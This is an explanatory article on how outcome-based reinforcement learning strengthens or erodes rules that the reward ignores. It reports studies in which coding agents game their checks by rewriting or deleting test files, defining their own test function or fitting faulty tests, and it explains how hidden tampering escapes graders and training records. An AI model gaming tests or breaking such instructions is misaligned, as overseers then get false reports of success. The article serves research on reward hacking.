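# How constraints the reward never mentions survive or erode when language models are trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning

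## Outcome rewards, policy gradients and constraints outside the reward

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, gets a score for each, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The score usually depends only on the result, but the instructions for a task often cover other things too, such as which files to leave alone, which customers not to call, and what to verify before acting. A model may follow these instructions when training begins, even though it gets no credit for doing so. Whether it still follows them at the end depends on how the training method calculates updates to the model and on how following them affects the chance of success.

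### Policies, rollouts and outcome rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y | x). The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. For an agent, a model that works through tools, the rollout includes every action from opening the first file to submitting the work. Two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ, so a model may leave a file alone in some rollouts and edit it in others. It might follow an instruction in 99% of rollouts or in 99.99%, and training can change that rate.

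An *outcome reward* is a score computed only from the final result, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. When a program checks the result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In arithmetic, the program checks only the final answer, so different solutions can receive the same reward, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. In programming, it runs tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the procedure for whole software projects. Developers collect pairs of a bug report and its fix from public repositories and reset the project to its state before the fix. The agent gets the report and works on the files. A grader then runs hidden tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it, on the project as the agent left it.

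*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the usual argument for such rewards, which is that they are reliable and "not directly manipulable by the policy". That holds as long as the agent can't tamper with or exploit the tests, but often it can. *Coding or Cheating?* lists known ways to get around the tests, such as changing or deleting them, writing code that recognises their inputs, and exiting early with a success status.

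### The policy gradient

Training changes the model's parameters so as to raise the average reward, which is the sum, over all possible responses, of π(y | x) times the reward r(x, y). Nobody can list all the responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the gradient of the sum into an average over sampled rollouts, which a modest number of samples can estimate. Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. With a baseline b, the estimate from a single rollout, as in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), is

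g = (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Moving the parameters in the direction of ∇ log π(y | x) makes response y more probable. The bracketed term sets the size and sign of the step, so the update raises the probability of responses that scored above the baseline and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

The bracketed term is the *advantage*, the amount by which a rollout's reward exceeds the baseline. A natural baseline is the expected reward, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it as an example. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every response, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels out. It does reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, computes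 its baseline from the other rollouts sampled for the same prompt.

The advantage belongs to the rollout as a whole, which matters a good deal for constraints. In GRPO, as Mao and colleagues explain, every token in a response receives the same advantage, whichever step it belongs to. If an agent reads the code, repairs half of it, rewrites a test and passes, the update makes rewriting the test more likely along with the honest repair.

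Optimising hard for the reward alone can lead to degenerate text and a loss of variety, so developers often penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) writes the objective as expected reward minus a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The divergence is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's. It is zero when the policies agree. This *KL penalty* contains no term for any particular rule. If the reference policy breaks a rule in 1% of rollouts, the penalty favours keeping the rate near 1%, and it penalises a fall to zero as well as a rise.

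### What makes a constraint unrewarded

A constraint is a requirement on how the agent does its task. It is *unrewarded* when the reward has no term for compliance, so two rollouts with the same outcome receive the same reward even if only one of them violates the constraint. The constraint may still appear in the prompt, where it influences which rollouts the policy produces, and following it may also change the chance of a good outcome.

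The responses that earn the reward for a given prompt form its *accepted set*. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that the RLVR objective is the total probability a policy assigns to this set, and that every policy that puts all its probability there reaches the maximum. The paper is about the variety of correct solutions, but its proof applies to any difference between accepted responses. An agent that always succeeds by breaking rules the reward doesn't check therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds while following them.

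Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide the responses that the checker accepts into correct responses and hacks, which are incorrect. They prove that in general nobody can determine from the training record alone whether hacks are present, even if the record includes every response, reward and gradient. This result applies only partly to constraints, because a broken rule is often much easier to detect than a wrong answer. For example, a rule against editing a file can be checked by comparing the file before and after the rollout. Such a constraint stays unrewarded only because nobody includes that comparison in the reward.

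A constraint becomes a penalised constraint once the reward includes a penalty for breaking it, which changes the payoff from a violation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which a model must combine given numbers into a target by editing one file, solution.py, but can also rewrite test.py, the file that checks the answer. In one variant, a genuine solution earned 1 and a detected hack earned 1 − p, with p between 0.25 and 0.75. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises the offending action itself and keeps the outcome reward. In its experiment on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a command shell, a model of four billion parameters took 3.71 harmful actions per episode after training on the outcome alone, and 0.66 when the penalty was added. Task success was statistically the same with and without the penalty, but it was only about 10%, so the experiment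 leaves open how much such a penalty would reduce task success for an agent that usually succeeds.

### Which reward hacks break a rule

Reward hacking is the wider phenomenon of earning a high score without doing the intended task. Moya and colleagues use the definition from Skalse and co-authors (2022), in which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score while lowering true performance. This definition doesn't refer to instructions. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward without unlearning any habit of compliance, if no rule forbids exploiting it. An agent that repairs solution.py correctly but also tidies up test.py against instructions has broken a rule without hacking the reward.

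Experiments on reward hacking are therefore evidence about constraints only when the hack breaks a rule that the prompt states or that any competent reader of the task would take as given. For example, the prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) range from an invitation to hack at every opportunity, through a neutral description of the hacks, to the instruction "do not resort to reward hacks". A model that overwrites the grader follows the first prompt but violates the last.

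By this standard, the main experiments of Khalifa and colleagues are indirect evidence. In the default prompt, they ask the model for edited versions of both files and say it will be rewarded only if the test passes. They never forbid changing test.py, but they do ask for an arithmetic solution, and a checker rewritten to always return "True" is plainly not one. Two other versions of the prompt include the ban, and results from those are direct evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on examples that included a few hacks, reached a hacking rate above 96% under the default prompt. With either ban in the prompt, training brought hacking below 20%. The instruction was only partly successful, because genuine solutions fell to zero under the stricter wording and levelled off near 40% under the milder one.

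The violation rate also depends on which rule is being measured. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost exclusively by overriding test.py. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of cases, always by changing the target number in solution.py to one it could reach, so its violation rate would have been zero under a ban on editing test.py.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found the same split in finished models. They gave agents 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, but added that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass. In 120 episodes each, Qwen3.7-Plus edited the test file 18 times and DeepSeek V4 Pro 9 times. GPT-5.6 Sol never edited it, but in 103 episodes it wrote its solution to fit the faulty test.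 It is hard to be sure whether this was a violation, because the instructions conflicted. When the researchers added a statement that the specification takes priority, no cheating occurred in 280 further episodes, which suggests that much of it had depended on that ambiguity. Editing the test file was more clearly a violation, because the instructions explicitly banned it. The study measured models after training, so it cannot show whether training raised or lowered these rates.

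### A coding agent and its test file

One example is a coding agent that must make a set of tests pass by editing solution.py. The user tells it not to touch test.py. The grader runs test.py as the agent leaves it and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. A rollout is violating if it changes test.py in any way and compliant otherwise. Compliance covers only this rule, so a solution that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs would still count as compliant.

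Three numbers describe the agent at the start of training. The *violation rate* v, the probability that a rollout breaks the rule, is 1%. The success rate of compliant rollouts, s_C, is 20%. The success rate of violating rollouts, s_V, is 100%, since an agent that rewrites the tests can always make them pass. For simplicity, all three hold on every prompt. The pass rate is then

(1 − v) · s_C + v · s_V = 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.208

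or 20.8%. With that pass rate as the baseline, each kind of rollout has a definite advantage.

| Kind of rollout | Share of all rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant success | 19.8% | 1 | +0.792 |
| Compliant failure | 79.2% | 0 | −0.208 |
| Violating success | 1.0% | 1 | +0.792 |
| Violating failure | 0% | 0 | (−0.208) |

If the reward ignores a constraint, a success that violates it gets the same advantage as a compliant success. The average advantages still differ, because compliant rollouts fail four times in five and violating rollouts never fail. The average is 0.20 − 0.208 = −0.008 for compliant rollouts and +0.792 for violating ones. In a thousand rollouts, 208 pass and 10 of those involve tampering, so tampering makes up 1% of all rollouts but 4.8% of those that training reinforces.

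The figures are invented, but 1% is a plausible starting point. On tasks that no correct solution could pass, the edits Ozer and Nti counted occurred in 15% of episodes for Qwen3.7-Plus and 7.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 1.2% of the passing Countdown-Code solutions that Khalifa and colleagues collected from OpenAI's o4-mini were hacks.

### Constraints that conflict with success, leave it alone or help it

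The pass rate also equals s_C + v · (s_V − s_C), so the sign of s_V − s_C determines how the constraint affects the reward.

If s_V is greater than s_C, the constraint *conflicts* with success. The ban on editing test.py is an example. Its gap is 80 percentage points, so if the two success rates stay fixed, each extra percentage point of violations adds 0.8 points to the pass rate. If the two rates are equal, the constraint is *neutral*, and the pass rate is the same at any level of violation. An instruction to write code comments in British spelling would normally be neutral. If s_V is smaller than s_C, the constraint *helps*. Suppose the rule were to read the error log before editing, and agents that skipped the log passed only 5% of the time. Violating rollouts would then have a clearly negative average advantage, so the outcome reward would favour following the rule even though the rule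 is not part of the reward.

Li and Shi use "outcome-neutral" more broadly. They apply it to rules such as respecting business hours, completing required authentication or not repeatedly ringing an unresponsive user, because keeping these rules does not settle whether the task gets solved. They also note that breaking them often raises the apparent success rate. Under the comparison of s_V with s_C, a rule whose violation raises that rate is in conflict with success.

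How a rule relates to reward also depends on the grader and the agent's skill. If the grader restored the original test.py before running it, editing the file would gain nothing and an agent that tampered instead of solving the problem would fail, so the same instruction would help. With a more skilled agent, at s_C = 95%, the gap shrinks from 80 points to 5, so a rule that conflicts sharply with success on hard problems may be close to neutral on easy ones. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' observation that o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution.

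A model can fail to learn a rule even when success depends entirely on following it. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported a successful write but wrote nothing, so s_V was zero. The base model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. Every method that relied on reward alone ended at zero success because there were no compliant rollouts to reinforce. Adding one synthetic demonstration to training raised success on held-out tasks to 100%.

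## Why compliance is tested only when sampled rollouts differ

An agent that never breaks a rule is in the opposite position to Li and Shi's agent, which never followed one. No rollout shows what breaking the rule would have earned, so the outcome reward gives training no reason either to keep the habit or to drop it. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. An update depends on the sampled rollouts and on the reward each one earns.
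2. The reward has no term for an unrewarded constraint, so compliance can influence an update only through its association with success.
3. Such an association can appear only if some rollouts comply, others violate, and the two kinds succeed at different rates.
4. When every rollout complies, or when compliance makes no difference to success, the reward therefore puts no pressure on compliance in either direction.

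"Association" has an exact meaning here, and it comes from the way training turns rewards into changes of probability.

### The covariance law

The calculation is simplest for an idealised policy that stores a table with a separately adjustable number, a *logit*, for every response to every prompt. The softmax function turns the logits for a prompt into probabilities. The probability of response y, written π(y), is e raised to the logit of y, divided by the sum of e raised to the logit of each possible response. Raising one logit by 1 multiplies the odds of that response against any other by e, about 2.72. Language models don't store a table like this, but using one here isolates the effect of the reward.

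The version of policy gradient with the simplest result is the *natural gradient*, which measures a step by how much the probabilities change and not by how much the parameters change. For a softmax table, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows, a natural-gradient step multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on the advantage A(y), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

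new π(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(η·A(y))

Here η is the step size. If the steps are small and time t counts them in units of η, this becomes

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y)

Biologists call this the replicator equation, which describes how types with above-average fitness spread through a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) explains its link to the natural gradient.

The violation rate v is the total probability of the violating responses, so its rate of change is the sum of π(y)·A(y) over those responses. Let V be 1 for a violating rollout and 0 for a compliant one. The sum is then the average of V·A. Because the average advantage is zero, this equals the covariance of V and A, the standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. Violating rollouts succeed at rate s_V and the overall pass rate is s_C + v(s_V − s_C), so a violating rollout has an average advantage of (1 − v)(s_V − s_C).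 Hence

dv/dt = Cov(V, A) = v(1 − v)(s_V − s_C)

For the coding agent at the start of training, this is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.0079, so its violation rate rises by about 0.8 percentage points per unit of time.

The violation rate v changes only if some rollouts violate the constraint and others comply, since v(1 − v) is zero when v is 0 or 1. The two groups must also have different success rates, since otherwise s_V − s_C is zero. When both conditions hold, the sign of s_V − s_C alone determines whether the violation rate rises or falls.

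The law applies to each prompt separately. An agent might edit the tests in every rollout on the hardest tenth of its prompts and in none on the rest. Its overall violation rate would be 10%, but no prompt would produce both compliant and violating rollouts, so v(1 − v) would be zero on every prompt and the reward would change neither habit. An overall violation rate between 0% and 100% therefore doesn't prove that training is testing the rule.

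Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a law of the same shape for GRPO and tested the part about success rates. They sorted programs into good and bad and corrupted the grader by known amounts to set the gap between the two acceptance rates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for two epochs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the grader accepted good programs more often than bad ones and fell when it accepted bad ones more often, with the change of direction at a gap of zero. The experiment concerned wrong programs, not broken rules, but the law doesn't depend on why one class of responses succeeds more often, so compliant and violating rollouts can replace good and bad programs.

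GRPO uses an ordinary gradient, so the factor v(1 − v) appears squared in Rad and colleagues' equation. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that under an ordinary gradient the expected change in a logit is the response's probability times its advantage. The logits of rare responses therefore barely move. For a policy with a single logit for the choice between violating and complying, the extra factor of v(1 − v) slows the change about a hundredfold at v = 1% and ten-thousandfold at v = 0.01%.

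*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) derives a guarantee from this slowness. If two reward functions differ only on a set of responses that starts out improbable enough, training a simple softmax policy on exact gradients produces nearly the same policy with either one. The initial probability this allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so in a long enough run the guarantee eventually stops applying. Most language models train with Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so neither the natural-gradient speed nor the ordinary one applies exactly.

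### The log-odds form

The factor v(1 − v) disappears if one follows the odds of violation, v/(1 − v), on a logarithmic scale:

d/dt ln(v/(1 − v)) = s_V − s_C

Under multiplicative updates, the log-odds of a violation change at a speed equal to the gap in success rates, however rare violations are. A violation rate of 0.01% rises by far fewer percentage points than a rate of 1%, but its odds grow by the same factor.

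The coding agent's odds of tampering with the tests start at 1 to 99, or −4.60 in log-odds. If the gap stayed at 80 points, the log-odds would climb by 0.8 per unit of time. The agent would tamper in half of all rollouts at time 5.7 and in 99% at time 11.5.

But the 80-point gap shrinks as the agent learns to succeed without tampering. The updates that favour violating successes also favour compliant successes over compliant failures. Compliant successes and failures differ in reward by exactly 1, so the odds of success among compliant rollouts grow by a factor of e per unit of time.

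| Time | Success of compliant rollouts | Gap (points) | Violation rate | Violation rate if the gap stayed at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 60 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 65% | 35 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 93% | 7 | 4.5% | 19.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 1 | 4.8% | 55.1% |

The violation rate levels off at 4.8%, the same as tampering's share of the rewarded rollouts before training. Every rewarded response has the same advantage, so training raises all their probabilities by the same factor and lowers only those of the failures. The final odds of violation are 5 to 99, which is the starting odds times s_V/s_C. The *filter baseline* is the prediction that training raises the probability of the accepted set without changing the proportions inside it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state in *Wrong the Same Way* that it holds at every step of any multiplicative update that depends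 only on the reward.

The odds of a violation rise only fivefold here because the agent could already solve a fifth of its problems honestly. On a prompt where compliant rollouts succeed one time in a thousand, the odds rise 1,000-fold, and the same initial violation rate of 1% grows to 91%. If no honest solution exists, s_C stays at zero, so the gap in success rates never closes and the violation rate approaches 100%.

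### Responses that nobody sampled

The covariance law describes an average over every possible response, but a real update uses only a few rollouts. The update's effect on responses that weren't sampled depends on the baseline.

When the policy samples a response, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to the logit of any other response j, the derivative is −π_j, the negative of that response's probability. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives this formula. For a group of G rollouts with advantages A_1 to A_G, the gradient on the logit of response j is therefore

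g_j = (1/G) · [(sum of A_i over rollouts that equal j) − π_j · (sum of all A_i)]

When the baseline is the group's mean reward, the advantages sum to zero, so the second term vanishes. If no rollout equals response j, the first term is also zero. The logit of an unsampled response therefore has a gradient of exactly zero.

In a group of 16 rollouts where none edited test.py and 3 passed, each pass has an advantage of 13/16 and each failure has −3/16, so the advantages sum to zero. Training therefore changes the logits of the sampled responses but not those of any response that edits test.py. The probabilities of unsampled responses may still shift slightly, because all probabilities must sum to one, but they are all multiplied by the same factor, whether or not the response edits the tests.

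If all 16 rollouts pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Li and Shi illustrate this with four attempts at a bug fix that all fail the hidden test. The outcome reward alone produces no update, but adding a penalty for editing test files does, because the four attempts then differ in reward.

A unanimous group gives exactly zero advantage only when rewards are compared with the group mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) mentions comparing them with a constant instead, in which case even a unanimous group changes the policy. If the constant is 0.5 and all 16 rollouts pass, every advantage is +0.5, and the logit of each unsampled response falls in proportion to its probability. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) analyse a related update in which the logits of unsampled responses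 also fall whenever the sampled ones earn a positive total reward.

Compliance does not grow stronger over many groups just because it is the only behavior sampled in some of them. A rare violating response becomes slightly less likely after each group that lacks it and more likely after the occasional group that includes it. A baseline does not alter the average change in the policy, and *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that this also holds for the natural gradient. A constant baseline therefore adds noise to the compliance rate but does not steadily raise or lower it.

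### How often a rare violation turns up

On a given prompt, then, the rule comes under test only when a violation appears among the rollouts. The chance of at least one violation in a group of G is

1 − (1 − v)^G

For the coding agent, with v = 1% and G = 16, 14.9% of groups contain both compliant and violating rollouts, so training can compare the two. Plyusov and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group updates the policy while missing some rare set of successes. With the agent's numbers, that chance is 82.7%, and these groups train the agent on its coding without comparing compliance with violation. In the remaining 2.4% of groups, every rollout fails without a violation, so they don't update the policy.

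Over a whole run the numbers become large. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) uses the same two figures. That makes 8,192 rollouts a step. If the violation rate stayed constant, a run of 1,000 steps would meet the following numbers of violations:

| Violation rate | Chance of a violation in a group of 16 | Violations per step | Violations in 1,000 steps |
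|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 82 | about 82,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 8.2 | about 8,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.82 | about 820 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.008 | about 8 |

Rare violations are usually still sampled during training. If one rollout in 10,000 contains a violation, a single group will almost never include one, but a run of about 8.2 million rollouts will include about 820. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that softmax gives every response of finite length some probability, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. They add that n samples will seldom reveal anything whose rate is far below 1/n. A developer who inspects 1,000 rollouts before training has a 90% chance of finding no violation at a rate of 0.01%, and could easily and wrongly conclude that the agent never tampers.

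A sampled violation that passes gets no reinforcement if the other 15 rollouts in its group also pass, because all the rewards are then equal. This happens to 46% of violations when compliant rollouts succeed 95% of the time, but to almost none when they succeed 20% of the time. The rare violations that training reinforces therefore come disproportionately from hard prompts.

Violations also fall on few prompts. DAPO's dataset has 17,000 prompts, so 1,000 training steps would visit each one about 30 times and draw about 480 rollouts from it. At a violation rate of 0.01%, each prompt has a 4.7% chance of producing at least one violation. The 820 violations would fall on about 800 prompts. If the policy had a separate table for each prompt, training would never compare compliant and violating rollouts on the other 16,200.

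### Two agents with the same training record

A clean record proves little, because two coding agents could both leave test.py alone in every rollout of a long run for different reasons. The first never considers editing the tests in its reasoning. The second was trained earlier with a grader that restored the original test.py before running it, so edits never earned reward and it stopped making them. It would still edit the file wherever that would affect the grade, but the present run uses the same kind of grader.

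If the two agents solve the same problems, they earn the same rewards. Neither produces a violation, so the covariance between violation and advantage is zero for both, and the reward does not make the second agent more like the first. Suppose a customer then runs both agents in a project where nobody restores the tests. The first agent still complies and the second tampers, although their training records showed no difference.

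This setup is slightly idealized. A real version of the second agent would occasionally edit test.py, and those rollouts would fail under the restoring grader, so training would make the edits even rarer. That would make the agent more reliable under this grader but provide no evidence about what it would do under a different one.

Models can learn conditional behavior of this kind. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on an equal mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on A questions only. The model came to behave almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions,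 although the questions under the two labels were identical. Rewarding Alice's answers to A questions had also made the model refuse B questions, a behavior the reward never scored. Because the researchers trained the two characters into the model deliberately, the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

Alice won because she earned more reward on the training questions. The two coding agents earn the same reward, so if one network contained both as components, multiplicative updates would leave their proportions unchanged, but ordinary gradient ascent would not. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among components tied for the highest reward, the one with the largest initial weight gains on the others. The agent that was more common at the start would then prevail, whatever its attitude to the rule.

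Hacks stay hidden in a training record for a similar reason, since the feedback doesn't depend on whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct answers. There is more hope of telling the two agents apart, because a developer can run both on prompts where tampering increases the reward and check the file afterwards. Including such prompts in the training run is riskier. It would expose the difference, but rewarding only the outcome would also reinforce the tampering.

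### The objection from shared weights

The table policy is a simplification, because a language model uses the same weights for every response to every prompt. When 16 compliant rollouts include some passes and some failures, they produce a gradient on those weights. The resulting update can change the probability of editing test.py on this prompt and on others, even though the gradient on the corresponding logit in the table would be zero.

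The objection is correct. Li and colleagues express the change in a response's log-probability as an average over all training prompts. The term for each prompt is the covariance between the reward on that prompt and a measure of how much the gradients overlap. The terms from other prompts are generally nonzero when weights are shared, and zero otherwise.

Experiments on problem-solving show the same thing at a larger scale. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems and tracked separate test problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training although the model never trained on them, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems, through the shared weights. (A problem with 256 failures may still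 have a success rate of up to about 1%, so luck could account for a few cases.) Even more problems stopped being solvable within 256 attempts. Wu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in ProRL-1.5B-v2, which lost 175 questions that its base model could solve and gained 48. These studies measured ability, not compliance, but if training can remove solutions that it never penalised, it could plausibly remove a habit of leaving test files alone.

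If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient to any weight. If the rewards differ but all the rollouts comply, the update favours whatever distinguishes the passing rollouts from the failing ones. Compliance is not one of those differences, so it can change only as a by-product. In the passing rollouts, the model may have read the instructions more carefully, in which case the update could strengthen rule-following in general. Or it may have made bolder changes across more files, in which case the update could make an edit to test.py more likely on some other prompt. The reward does not favour either of these effects over the other.

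Sharing also lets violations on some prompts affect behavior on others. In the run with 820 violations, any edits to test.py that earn an above-average reward on about 800 prompts can make tampering more likely on the 16,200 prompts where no sampled rollout tampered.

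## How the starting rate of violation decides the result

Multiplicative updates scale the odds of a violation by a factor that depends on how often compliant and violating rollouts succeed, so a policy that starts with more violations should end with more. Testing this requires models that differ in how often they violate the constraint before reinforcement learning and in little else. Khalifa and colleagues came close to this with Countdown-Code, where they could change the starting rate by keeping or removing about 190 training examples.

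### Countdown-Code with and without hacks in the data

In a Countdown-Code problem, the model might have to write an expression that equals 57 using the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, and it can edit both solution.py and test.py. The reward depends mainly on whether test.py passes, with a small extra reward for correct formatting. A second score, which is not part of the reward, records whether the expression solves the original problem. A hack is a response that passes test.py but doesn't solve the original problem.

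Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO directly to eight Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although the same loophole was available to them throughout.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on worked solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed test.py, including the 1.2% that were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several were exploiting the loophole. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation, which used the most probable token at each step. With ordinary random sampling,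 which is closer to how training generates rollouts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 85% of responses.

The most informative run repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the hacks removed from the data. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the share of genuine solutions settled at about 78%, higher than under any other countermeasure. The two versions of the model had seen almost the same examples of honest arithmetic, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation. Both also started with hacking rates close to zero, so a developer who looked at a few dozen responses before training would probably have thought them equally safe.

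Llama3.1-8B went through the same fine-tuning on contaminated data but kept a hacking rate near zero, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. It isn't clear why. These models may have learned less hacking from the data, or they may have solved enough problems honestly that hacking offered little advantage. Distinguishing these explanations would require precise measurements of how often each model hacked and how often it solved problems honestly just before reinforcement learning.

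### More hacks at the same data size

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data. They built sets of 2,000 examples in which hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20%, replacing honest solutions with hacks to keep the size fixed. For all three small models they tested, the version fine-tuned on the 5% set was the slowest to start hacking.

The end points differed by model. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% whatever the dose, so a higher dose only got it there sooner. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% data, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With the higher doses, both ended between 45% and 52%.

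The multiplicative law allows for both patterns, since the starting rate has a lasting effect only if honest success becomes common. A simple calculation comes fairly close for Qwen2.5-3B. It assumes that each version began hacking at the same rate as its data and that its honest attempts succeeded 22% of the time. The law then predicts that hacking rates of 5%, 10% and 20% will rise to 19%, 33% and 53%. The 22% was chosen to fit the lowest dose, so only the other two predictions test the law, and the middle one is too low. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the same calculation predicts 58% and 76% at the higher doses, which is too high.

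The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 hacks in the large dataset, but reached 80% after training on about 100 in the smallest-dose version of the small dataset. The small dataset also contained far fewer honest solutions, about 1,900 against 15,400, so the model probably had weaker arithmetic as well as a stronger tendency to hack, both of which would make hacking more likely.

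### Starting from almost nothing

The low rates in Countdown-Code came from examples that a teacher model had supplied. Models can also find a loophole without such examples. One widely used test bed has 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can define its own run_tests(), which then replaces the real tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of responses, or about once every four steps with batches of 256 rollouts. Yet hacking became dominant in every run after roughly 80 to 100 steps. On separate test problems, the trained model hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it gave a correct solution but also wrote its own version of the tests.

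That prompt did not forbid replacing the tests, so these runs are evidence about rare behaviour more than about disobedience. The model might have misunderstood what run_tests() was for, so researchers tried other prompts, with one run for each. Telling the model that the function checks test cases and raises an error on any failure reduced hacking to about 21%. The model also learned to hack when told that writing run_tests() would overwrite the evaluation.

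Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured the effect of the starting rate more directly. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of one word, which differed in each run. Because the word itself was rewarded, the experiment doesn't test an unrewarded constraint, but it shows how fast rewarded behaviour grows from different starting rates. The last column gives the distance from the starting rate to 50% in log-odds. If the log-odds rose at a constant speed, the number of steps needed to reach 50% would be proportional to that distance.

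| Word | Starting rate | Steps to reach 50% | Distance in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 6.4 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5.8 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5.4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 4.1 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 2.5 |

"Forgotten" and "midnight" both took a little over four steps to gain each unit of log-odds. "Ocean" and "copper" took about eight, and "Tuesday", which had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100, took more than fifteen. Rare words therefore grew more slowly than the multiplicative law predicts, which would be expected if training has to find them first and ordinary gradients barely change the probability of unlikely responses. The lowest rates are rough estimates. They all match counts out of 640 responses, which would make 0.16% a single appearance. Prime Intellect concludes that no rate is low enough to be safe, but the experiment supports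 this only down to about one response in 600.

### Why the starting rate is a poor forecast

The starting rate alone does not decide the result, so measuring it is not enough for a developer to know what to expect. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covered 325 training runs and more than 19 million rollouts on LeetCode problems, and recorded the first step at which at least half of all rollouts were hacks. Some policies with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach that point than policies with a lower one, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times.

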